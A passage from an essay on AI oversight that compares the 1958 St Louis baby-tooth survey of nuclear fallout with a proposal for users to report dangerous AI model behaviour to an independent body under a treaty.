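People can also supply evidence. Beginning in 1958, families in and around St Louis sent scientists about 300,000 baby teeth, which showed that radioactive strontium from nuclear tests was building up in children's bodies. This gave supporters of a test ban physical evidence to show politicians. AI users are better placed to gather evidence, because they see directly what the models do. If a treaty let them report dangerous behaviour to an independent body as well as to the company, regulators would no longer have to rely on developers to disclose their own failures.
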